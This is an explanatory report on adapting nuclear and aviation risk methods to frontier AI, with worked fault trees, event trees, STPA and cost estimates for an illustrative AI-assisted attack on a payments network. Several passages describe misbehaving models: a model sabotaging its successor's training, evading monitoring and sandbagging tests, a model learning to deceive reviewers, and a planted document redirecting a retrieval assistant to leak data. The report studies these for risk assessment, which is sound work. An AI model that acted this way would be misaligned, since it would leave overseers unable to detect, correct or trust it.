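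HSE also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. The American state laws on AI use nearly the same number of people but set no probability. Simply borrowing HSE's would be a mistake, because it comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE doubts that the figure suits even burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

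ALARP has recently been criticised for having no obvious stopping point. In Britain, the government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that ministers, not individual regulators, define tolerable risk. It also recommended replacing "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting ALARA, the American equivalent of ALARP, from its radiation rules while keeping its dose limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that reactor designers were "trying to hit a moving target", as quoted in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor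 licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

The complaint has some merit for an industry that already performs far better than its limits, but less for AI, where nobody knows how far a model is from any limit. A duty to adopt worthwhile safeguards requires only an estimate of what the next safeguard would achieve, which is easier to make than an estimate of the total risk. However, someone other than the developer has to decide what is reasonable.

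### Requirements that ignore probability

Both industries also rely on deterministic requirements, under which a system must survive a specified event, however unlikely. For a nuclear plant, these events are called design basis accidents. In the classic one, the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks completely and a piece of safety equipment also fails. The emergency cooling must still keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F. If an airliner loses an engine at the worst moment of its take-off run, it must still be able to either stop on the remaining runway or climb away safely.

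The US Navy goes further with SUBSAFE, the programme it set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. To certify a boat, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about materials, welds and tests that an inspector can verify. It does not accept a calculated probability of flooding as a substitute, because an inspector cannot verify one. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training must also have helped, and the programme works partly because it covers a single, well-understood danger.

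Deterministic rules protect only against the events that someone thought to specify. Fukushima's designers had planned for a tsunami of less than six metres, but the one in 2011 was about 14. This is a good reason to calculate probabilities as well, and Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of the two approaches in all five industries they examined, including submarines. The balance between the two is still shifting, and a licensing framework for new American reactors that the NRC unveiled in March 2026 lets designers use risk analyses to set safety requirements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

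For the payments network, a deterministic rule could require the operator to restore service within three days if its main settlement system fails, whatever the cause. Meeting that rule would keep losses below the illustrative harm threshold. A drill could test whether the operator meets it, without anyone having to estimate how many criminals have access to which model.

Writing such a rule for the model itself is much harder. Touzet and colleagues argue that current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees, and call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. In the meantime, a regulator could borrow the rule on single failures and require a developer to show that if any one safeguard failed, the others would still prevent a catastrophe. This helps only if the safeguards fail independently, which they don't if one trick gets past both the model's training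 to refuse and the filter that screens its answers.

### How the targets have held up

Nuclear power's safety record is worse than its targets. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in major accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American limit for core damage. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Counts that include partial melting at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, give higher rates.

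The American goals never applied to Chernobyl or Fukushima, so the fairer test is the United States, where one core has melted in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be 39%, so the record does not refute the target. The evidence is less favorable to the Reactor Safety Study. Three Mile Island happened within roughly the first 500 American reactor-years, and the study's estimate implied only a 2% or 3% chance of a meltdown that early. Operators then changed their equipment and training, which improved the later record but also means that it comes from plants that differ from the earlier ones.

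The record on large releases is much more worrying outside the United States. Chernobyl and Fukushima amount to two such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the rate in the 1986 proposal. American plants have had none, but 5,000 reactor-years are too few to confirm a limit of one in a million per reactor-year. The same problem affects any attempt to show from experience that a failure is very rare. At Fukushima, one wave flooded the backup power for several reactors at once. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate generators would have given a figure that was too low, because that calculation assumes the generators fail independently.

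Boeing underestimated the severity of a failure on the 737 MAX before anyone calculated its probability. The company had added software called MCAS, which could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Its engineers classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The FAA allows a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. It also allows a major failure to result from a single fault, and MCAS took its readings from a single sensor.

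Faulty readings from that sensor led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had earlier tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. If the failure had been classified correctly, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the design, however reliable the sensor was.

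The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so it was poorly placed to catch the mistake. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its life without a fix. The agency had already sent pilots new instructions, and it let the airplane keep flying. In response, Congress passed a certification law in 2020, and the FAA now asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. Like Boeing, AI developers can be tempted to assume that a human will notice what a system is doing and step in.

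### What AI lacks

The targets worked as well as they did because engineers understood their machines well enough to list the parts of a cooling system, work out what would follow if each part failed, and design a backup. A frontier model has no such parts list. Touzet and colleagues explain that its internal structure comes from fitting enormous numbers of variables to data, so its developers have no complete blueprint of how it works. Aviation has a milder version of this problem with complex electronics and software, because engineers wrote both the requirements and the code and can compare the two. For these systems, the FAA supplements the usual failure analysis with "development assurance", which means checking how engineers specified, built and verified the system.

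Failure data is even scarcer. A manufacturer can run a thousand valves until they break, and the FAA uses its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable" in this way. A criminal, however, looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Once someone finds a way around a model's safeguards and publishes it, the failure rate for that attack can rise from nearly zero to nearly one overnight. Past averages are a poor guide to such a change, which is why the NRC's decision to leave out sabotage is so important for AI.

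Data is also useful only while the design stays the same, and developers replace a model within months. Customers also change a model's abilities by connecting it to new tools. Running several copies to check one another is a weaker safeguard than fitting an aircraft with a second engine, since every copy has the same flaws.

Having an independent regulator is the only condition that governments could meet without a scientific advance. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies mainly governed themselves, and the newer state laws let them decide what level of risk is acceptable. A regulator would also need its own expertise to challenge a developer's assumptions, which the FAA did not do with MCAS.

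AI developers can still use the older methods to classify harms by severity, assume that safeguards will fail and require operators to recover from an attack. They cannot yet show that a model meets a limit like one in a billion, or even 1 in 10,000. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a sensible approach to this problem. Under its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors may concentrate mainly on the hazard when it is high or when they know too little about the risk. For the payments network, that would mean restricting a model that can carry out the attack on a replica, even if nobody can say how likely a real attack is.

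## Writing a failure scenario step by step

Before anyone can test a model on a replica of the payments network, someone has to write down what the attack consists of. Touzet and colleagues recommend that a scenario name the hazard that starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard could stop them, and the final harm. Safety engineers have several techniques for working this out, most of them designed for machines with parts that break:

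| Technique | What the analyst starts with | What the analysis produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | The combinations of causes that would bring it about |
| Event tree | One initiating event | The outcomes that could follow, depending on which safeguards work |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | A list of components | The ways each could fail, with causes and effects |
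| Bow-tie diagram | One critical event in the middle of the chain | A picture of its causes, its consequences and the safeguards on either side |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The losses to prevent and a map of who controls what | Unsafe commands, and rules that would prevent them |

### Fault trees

A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top and its causes underneath, joined by logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

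Suppose the top event is that the payments network stays down for more than three days, which in the illustrative example pushes losses past $1 billion. Two things must both happen. The attackers must damage the main settlement system so badly that repairs take more than three days (A), and the backup must fail to take over. The backup fails if the attackers disable it too (B₁) or if it was already faulty (B₂). In symbols:

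Long outage = A AND (B₁ OR B₂) = (A AND B₁) OR (A AND B₂)

The two pairs on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the outage. Preventing either event in a pair blocks that route to the outage. Touzet and colleagues suggest that analysts study these sets first, because they are the most direct routes to failure.

Now suppose that one administrator account controls both systems. Someone who stole it could cause both A and B₁, so the theft alone would be a cut set, and the backup would not protect against it. Drawing the tree can expose this weakness before anyone estimates a probability, and the operator can fix it by giving each system a separate administrator account.

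### The payments attack as an event tree

An event tree runs forward in time. At each branch, a step of the attack either succeeds or fails, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. The attack on the payments network needs four branches:

| Branch | Question | Outcome if the answer is no | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Does the group use the model to attack the network within T months? | No attack | Reports on criminal groups, misuse that the developer detects |
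| Entry | Does the group get into the operator's systems? | Failed attack | Trials on the replica |
| Spread | Does it reach the settlement system and stop it? | Intrusion without an outage | Trials that begin inside the replica |
| Damage | Do losses pass $1 billion? | Costly outage below the threshold | Recovery drills, estimates of daily losses |

Each of the four yes-or-no questions applies only if the answer to the previous one was yes, because a "no" ends the attack. There are therefore five possible outcomes, one of which is the catastrophe. If most participants in a trial fail to get into the replica, the testers learn almost nothing about what the model could do after a break-in, so they need a separate trial in which participants start inside.

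Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence and fault trees to explain why particular safeguards fail. The fault tree above covers one way of reaching the last "yes". Either tree could be much more detailed, with "spread" alone divided into a dozen steps, but each new branch needs its own evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop doubted whether extra complexity was justified with the data now available, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. Four branches are enough here until someone has evidence that would distinguish between finer steps.

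The tree also leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. In a real attack, staff might expel the intruders, who then get back in two days later by another route. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are snapshots, with one likely route of attack and one assumed set of defences.

### Components and barriers

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a system one component at a time. One row of the table might cover the developer's monitoring of user accounts. The monitoring could miss the attack because the criminals spread their requests over many accounts, and they would then keep their access to the model. An extended version ranks the rows by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Engineers usually score each factor out of ten and multiply the scores, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability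 by consequence applies too.

Touzet and colleagues try the method on the training meant to make a model behave well. The failure is that the model learns to deceive, the cause is that training rewards answers that fool human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. The row is useful as a warning, but training is not a component like a valve, and a frontier model has no parts list to work through. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may also fail in a new way while it is running.

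A bow-tie diagram works better when the safeguards belong to different organisations. In the payments case, the critical event in the middle could be attackers gaining control of the settlement system. The left side shows the routes to that event and the barriers along them, such as the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring and the operator's login checks. The right side shows the consequences, along with the backup system and recovery plan that could limit them. The AI developer's barriers are all on the left. If the attackers get past them, the size of the loss depends on the operator, so a developer that examines only its own safeguards misses the ones that limit the loss.

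### When nothing breaks

STPA is meant for accidents that happen even though every part works. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the system's controllers, which may be people, teams, programs or AI agents, and the commands each one gives. For each command, they consider how giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could be unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each of these unsafe cases could come about.

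Suppose the developer's safety team tunes its monitoring for a model that can only answer questions. A month later, the product team lets the model run programs by itself. The monitoring works as designed and the product team follows its procedures, but the payments group now has a tool that nobody is monitoring properly. A component-by-component analysis could easily miss this, because no component has failed. In STPA, the unsafe command is the product team's decision to add the new ability before the safety team updated the monitoring.

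The next step is to write a rule that prevents the unsafe command. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes one that fits this case, which requires safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the date of each new ability with the date of the last safeguard test. However, STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show that a model meets a risk threshold.

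Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests using traditional techniques for risks that follow a direct chain from cause to harm, and STPA for those that arise from feedback and from interactions between many small failures. The payments attack is direct enough for an event tree, but the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems is not, because no single event goes wrong.

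### Choosing which scenarios to write

A developer cannot draw a tree for every possible misuse of a general-purpose model. One solution is to sort scenarios by actor, target and method, and then write out a representative few. Three kinds of actor, four targets and five methods would give 60 combinations. The payments attack combines a criminal group, a payments operator and extortion by outage. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that uses such a grid to estimate annual damage. The grid suits misuse best, since loss of control may have no human attacker to list as the actor.

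Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system instead. They divide its relevant "aspects" into capabilities (such as planning), domain knowledge (such as expertise in computer security) and affordances (such as internet access). A fourth category covers the parts of the world where harm would occur. Assessors take one aspect at a time and consider what harm would become possible if it were at the highest level plausible for that system while the others stayed fixed. They then look at pairs of aspects.

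From each aspect, the assessors trace a pathway to a harm. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to the collection it consults. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the collection. When the assistant later retrieves the document during a routine query, it follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. Assessors can trace this pathway forward from the assistant's ability to take in documents, or backward from the loss of privacy. Doing both provides a check, because if no pathway leads to a harm, the forward analysis may have missed something.

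Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider two kinds of hazard. A model may succeed at something people do not want, as in the payments attack, or fail at something they do want, as when the operator's own AI assistant deletes the backup while tidying files. The researchers expect the first kind to cause the larger harms. Standard measures such as accuracy are poor at detecting it, because a model that breaks into a network efficiently has made no error.

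This breadth limits depth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the choice by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a good policy for a first survey, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model also needs a few scenarios detailed enough to test.

### Meta's method

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, begins with catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write "threat scenarios" that could bring it about, identify the abilities a model would need to contribute, and choose tests for those abilities. Meta argues that outcomes make a better starting point because they change less than models do. An outcome qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

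- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway, with at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can bring about the outcome as described with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent them.

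Whether the payments attack is net new depends on the wording. "An outage of the payments network" fails because a state intelligence service might already be able to cause one, but "an outage caused by a small criminal group at low cost" could pass because Meta considers the actor, scale and cost. The losses begin immediately, and the attack passes the plausibility test because the developer has a replica. It is harder to determine whether the attack is catastrophic, because Meta's cyber outcomes refer to "significant financial loss" without giving a figure.

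Small changes in wording also affect what a company tests. In the 2025 version of the framework, one cyber scenario was an end-to-end automated attack on a fully patched network with the best available defences. In the 2026 version, the model "substantially contributes" to an attack on a network with defences typical of its kind. A model that does half the work of breaking into an ordinary company would fit only the new scenario. The new version is more realistic, because criminals can choose poorly defended targets.

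Requiring a scenario that testers can simulate keeps the method practical but favours dangers that are easy to test. Meta treats the gradual loss of human oversight as an emerging concern because methods for assessing it are too immature. It also leaves some slow or partly reversible harms to other company processes, though these harms could still be catastrophic.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that only Meta and xAI, of 12 companies, published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. But Meta withholds the individual steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. This is reasonable, since a complete list could help an attacker, but it means the public can't check whether the tests cover the steps that matter. An outside auditor with confidential access could check this.

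### A loss-of-control scenario

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with potential for significant real-world impact, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The invented sabotage case, in which a model tampers with the training of its successor, could lead there. At the same level of detail as the payments attack, it looks like this:

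| Branch | What happens | What staff can observe | What they cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A model alters its successor's training data to serve an aim its developer did not intend | Which files the model can change, and the changes themselves if the logs are intact | The aim |
| Evasion | The company's monitoring misses the change | How many changes it catches when testers plant them | How many real changes it has missed |
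| Inheritance | The successor acquires the unintended aim | Whether small models trained on deliberately altered data acquire such an aim | Whether a successor that behaves well in tests has it |
| Loss of control | The company deploys the successor and cannot correct it or shut it down | Whether staff can shut down today's models in a drill | Whether they could shut down a more capable model that resists |

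In the payments case, the operator would at least notice the outage. Here, staff would see a year without alarms whether the model had never tried anything or had evaded the monitoring every time. Meta therefore tests what a model is able to do. In one test, the testers give a model a main task and a side task with a competing objective to see whether it can do both well. In a harder version, they also check whether it can identify the monitoring and evade it undetected.

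If a model lacks the ability, the scenario stops at the second branch. However, a model that has the ability might recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. Meta's framework lists this as a separate threat scenario, in which behaviour in tests fails to predict behaviour in use. A poor score is therefore reassuring only if the testers have another reason to think the model was trying.

The table also has no branch for damage. Meta does not try to list the harms that would follow from loss of control, and assumes that a catastrophe would eventually happen. This cautious assumption is probably useful for deciding what to test, but a sceptic could accept every step in the table and still doubt that losses would pass any particular threshold.

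STPA helps with the steps that staff cannot observe, because some of its rules do not depend on knowing the model's aim. If the staff who approve the successor rely on logs that the current model can edit, their feedback is unreliable whatever that aim is. The company can fix this by keeping the logs where the model cannot change them, and an inspector can confirm that it has done so.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote

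As with reactors, nobody can list every way a general-purpose model might fail. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this, and Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded that many current methods may therefore produce only a lower bound on the risk. If the listed scenarios together are already too likely, and the estimates are sound, the developer has good reason to hold the model back. But if they are acceptably unlikely, the total risk may still be too high because of scenarios missing from the list.

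There is also no agreed test for when a list is long enough. Analysts of cyberattacks can compare theirs with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, which also has no historical cases to learn from.

The usual reply is to make the search more systematic, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their taxonomy of aspects. An assessor who has written nothing under "financial systems" can see the gap and fill it, but even filling in every heading does not show how many scenarios are still missing. The taxonomy is meant to be comprehensive only at its upper levels, and the specific hazards beneath them are examples. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten aspects make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and for groups of three or more Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats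 instead of checking every group.

Concentrating on bottlenecks is more promising, because a safeguard at a step that many scenarios share can also stop some that nobody wrote. Meta takes this approach to loss of control, reasoning that many pathways involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms. In the payments case, a long outage looks like such a step. An operator that can restore service within three days is protected against many attacks that its staff never imagined, but not all of them. Criminals could steal more than $1 billion by quietly diverting payments without causing an outage. The bottleneck can also change. If models make it easy to enter a network, spreading through it may become the hardest step.

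Developers can also revise their scenarios after incidents, and fault trees are useful for this. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how engineers can use them to work out why something went wrong as well as what might go wrong. If the payments network went down for a week and none of the tree's cut sets had occurred, the operator would know that the tree had missed a route to failure. Meta plans to review its framework at least once a year and to draw on serious incidents and near misses when adding risks. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to updating its risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Such updates would let a company learn from some failures before they hurt anyone.

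Incident reports often contain too little detail to support much revision of a scenario. Jackson and colleagues note that the reports frequently omit which AI capabilities were involved, and that it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from the attackers'. Revision also depends on someone noticing the failure while there is still time to respond, which successful sabotage would prevent.

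## Estimating the probability and size of the harm

The event tree for the payments attack has four branches but no numbers. To fill it in, an analyst has to estimate how often criminals try, how often each step succeeds and how large the losses would be, with hardly any past attacks to count. These illustrative figures show how the calculation works:

| | Attempts a year | Entry succeeds | Spread succeeds | Losses pass $1 billion | Catastrophes a year |
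|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new model | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| With the new model | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The last column is the product of the others. The table counts attempts because several similar groups might attack, some of them repeatedly, whereas the first branch of the tree was a yes-or-no question about one group. As in the tree, each probability applies only to attackers who completed the previous step.

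Criminals would cause losses above $1 billion about once in 50 years without the new model and about once in six years with it, an increase of 0.14 catastrophes a year. These figures are frequencies rather than probabilities, because a year could include two catastrophes. If successful attacks occur independently of one another, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2.0%, without the model and 1 − e^(−0.16), or 14.8%, with it. These are q and p in the rewritten memo for a 12-month period, so the uplift is about 13 percentage points.

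The frequency rises eightfold because the model doubles three of the factors. The fourth stays the same because it depends mainly on how quickly the operator restores payments. Better backups that cut this factor from 0.05 to 0.025 would halve the risk whether or not the attackers had the model.

### Six steps from a scenario to a range

In a real assessment, each of these numbers needs a source. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for finding them. The method was developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

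Analysts first choose representative scenarios and then break each one into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Counting attackers and attempts separately helps because a model could attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster. Analysts can split the probability of success much further, into probabilities for the individual steps of an attack. Experts find these narrower questions easier to answer, but each may picture a different way of carrying out a step, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

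In the third step, the modellers estimate the baseline from incident reports, case studies and historical rates, and ask a specialist to check it. To test this check, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person. Their baseline also leaves out the help that attackers can already get from last year's models.

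Fourth, the analysts choose key risk indicators, which are measurements used to tell whether a risk is rising. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A trial comparing how people perform with and without the model would be more informative, but it is expensive and its results go out of date when the next model is released.

In the fifth step, expert elicitation, analysts ask specialists structured questions to turn a test result into a probability. In the payments case, an analyst might ask, "If this is the hardest task the model can reliably solve, how likely is the group to get into the operator's systems?", where "reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately.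 Analysts repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to link benchmark scores to probabilities, so they can estimate the effect of a new model without consulting the experts again.

In the sixth step, the analysts combine the answers. They first turn each expert's range for a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). With α = 4 and β = 6, for example, the mean is 0.4, as in the "entry" column above, and 90% of the probability lies between about 0.17 and 0.66. The number of attempts and the dollar amounts can exceed 1, so the analysts use a stretched Beta distribution for them, called a PERT distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If attempts could range from 20 to 80 a year and 35 is most likely, the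 mean is 40.

A computer then draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range of results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses only one expert's curves, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step produces some very pessimistic results.

The range shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss. It does not include random variation from year to year, so the top of the range is not an estimate of the loss in the worst year.

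### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attacks range from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. The most detailed example is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment. The baseline is:

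10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That amounts to 128 successful attacks. Each costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting victims who refuse to pay. Even this baseline is uncertain. Published averages for ransom payments included $2.73 million and about $550,000, and differed partly because they covered different years and sizes of company. As a check, the modellers calculated that the criminals would earn about $210,000 each before costs, which they considered plausible.

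To estimate the effect of AI, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine accepted. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, because it had ten factors and five test tasks for each. The team could not afford to repeat this for the other eight models, so it had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then looked for implausible answers. The simulated experts also estimated the small-company model, which allowed a comparison with the humans:

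| AI available to the attackers | Low end (5th percentile) | Most likely | High end (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

These are the simulated experts' estimates of yearly losses. In the first row, the high end is about 200 times the low end. The most likely value is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but this doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the simulated results are so lopsided that their average can be far above their most likely value. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

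The AI of October 2025 raised estimated average losses in seven of the nine models. Estimated losses fell in the other two, which covered espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses and so lowered the average. At least part of AI's apparent benefit to defenders was therefore an artefact of these ranges.

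The models also differ from the payments table in estimating total losses over a year. Ransomware attacks on small companies could cost $2 billion in total without any single attack costing more than a few million, so none of them would pass a harm threshold of $1 billion for one incident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a stated amount. They also expect their method to underestimate risk when a few enormous losses account for much of the total, and recommend modelling those losses separately. The payments table does this crudely by giving losses above $1 billion their own branch.

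### When the steps move together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. Suppose the developer of the payments model is unsure how much it helps criminals. There could be 20 or 60 attempts a year, entry could succeed with probability 0.2 or 0.6, and spread with probability 0.1 or 0.3. If the two values of each factor are equally likely, the averages are the same as before: 40, 0.4 and 0.2. The result still depends on whether the factors are linked:

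| Catastrophes a year | Chance if the factors are independent | Chance if they rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.06 | 3 in 8 | None |
| 0.18 | 3 in 8 | None |
| 0.54 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| **Average** | **0.16** | **0.28** |

If the factors are perfectly correlated, the average added risk rises from 0.14 to 0.26 catastrophes a year, and the worst case becomes four times as likely. That assumption is extreme, but some correlation is realistic. In a workshop paper based on discussions among 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. The number of attackers should also rise with the chance of success, a link Murray and colleagues admit they left out.

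Trials can introduce a similar error. Suppose that half of the 40 attempts come from skilled groups, whose chances of success at the three steps are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.09, and half from unskilled ones, whose chances are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. The averages are again 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. But the skilled groups alone would cause 20 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.09, or about 0.38 catastrophes a year, more than twice the original estimate. The attackers who get into the network are mostly skilled, so they are better than average at the next step. The results of a trial that starts every participant inside the replica would not reflect this. Testers could avoid the error by giving extra weight to the results of participants who also broke in. Murray and colleagues avoid it when questioning experts by asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one.

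A Bayesian network can represent links like these. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. For the payments attack, one box could stand for the model's general skill at hacking, with arrows to attempts, entry and spread. If the model then did unexpectedly well in the entry trial, the network would also raise the estimates for attempts and spread.

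Murray and colleagues use simple networks to combine their steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give the network a larger role in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They start from a limit that a regulator or company cares about and map the factors, including defences, that determine whether a threat crosses it. Their worked example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. An analyst could use such a network to examine how far better email filters could offset more convincing messages.

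Analysts can also update the network as evidence arrives, which matters when the threat changes quickly. Jackson and colleagues, for example, describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By that November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by itself.

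But a network can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which would have to come from the same few experts. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so it, like the event tree, leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. For example, more criminals will try if the first attacks pay well, and the operator will spend more on defence if losses mount. For the payments attack, adding a box for the model's general skill would probably fix the largest error without requiring hundreds of new estimates.

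### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

Researchers can also skip the steps and directly ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is, who can then allow for such reactions and for scenarios that nobody has written down. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked both people and AI models. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered in May and June 2026, and in September the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and counts it as AI-caused if AI was the "proximate cause".

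| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, expert panel | Not given | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Although the wording of the questions differed slightly between the panel and AIRO, the AI models gave clearly higher risk estimates than the experts for the years after 2030. AI accounted for about 70% of the total risk up to 2050 in the models' estimates, compared with roughly half in the experts' estimates.

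AIRO's figures are the medians of forecasts by GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models are less independent than four separate forecasters, because two come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Their median for the next 12 months was 0.01%. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the risk after that would have to average about 0.14% a year, 14 times as much.

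The forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves. The Institute asked each model to predict the top score six months later on an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, meaning faster progress than it expected, the forecast risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This resembles the fifth step of the SaferAI method, but uses one general score instead of tests chosen for particular steps.

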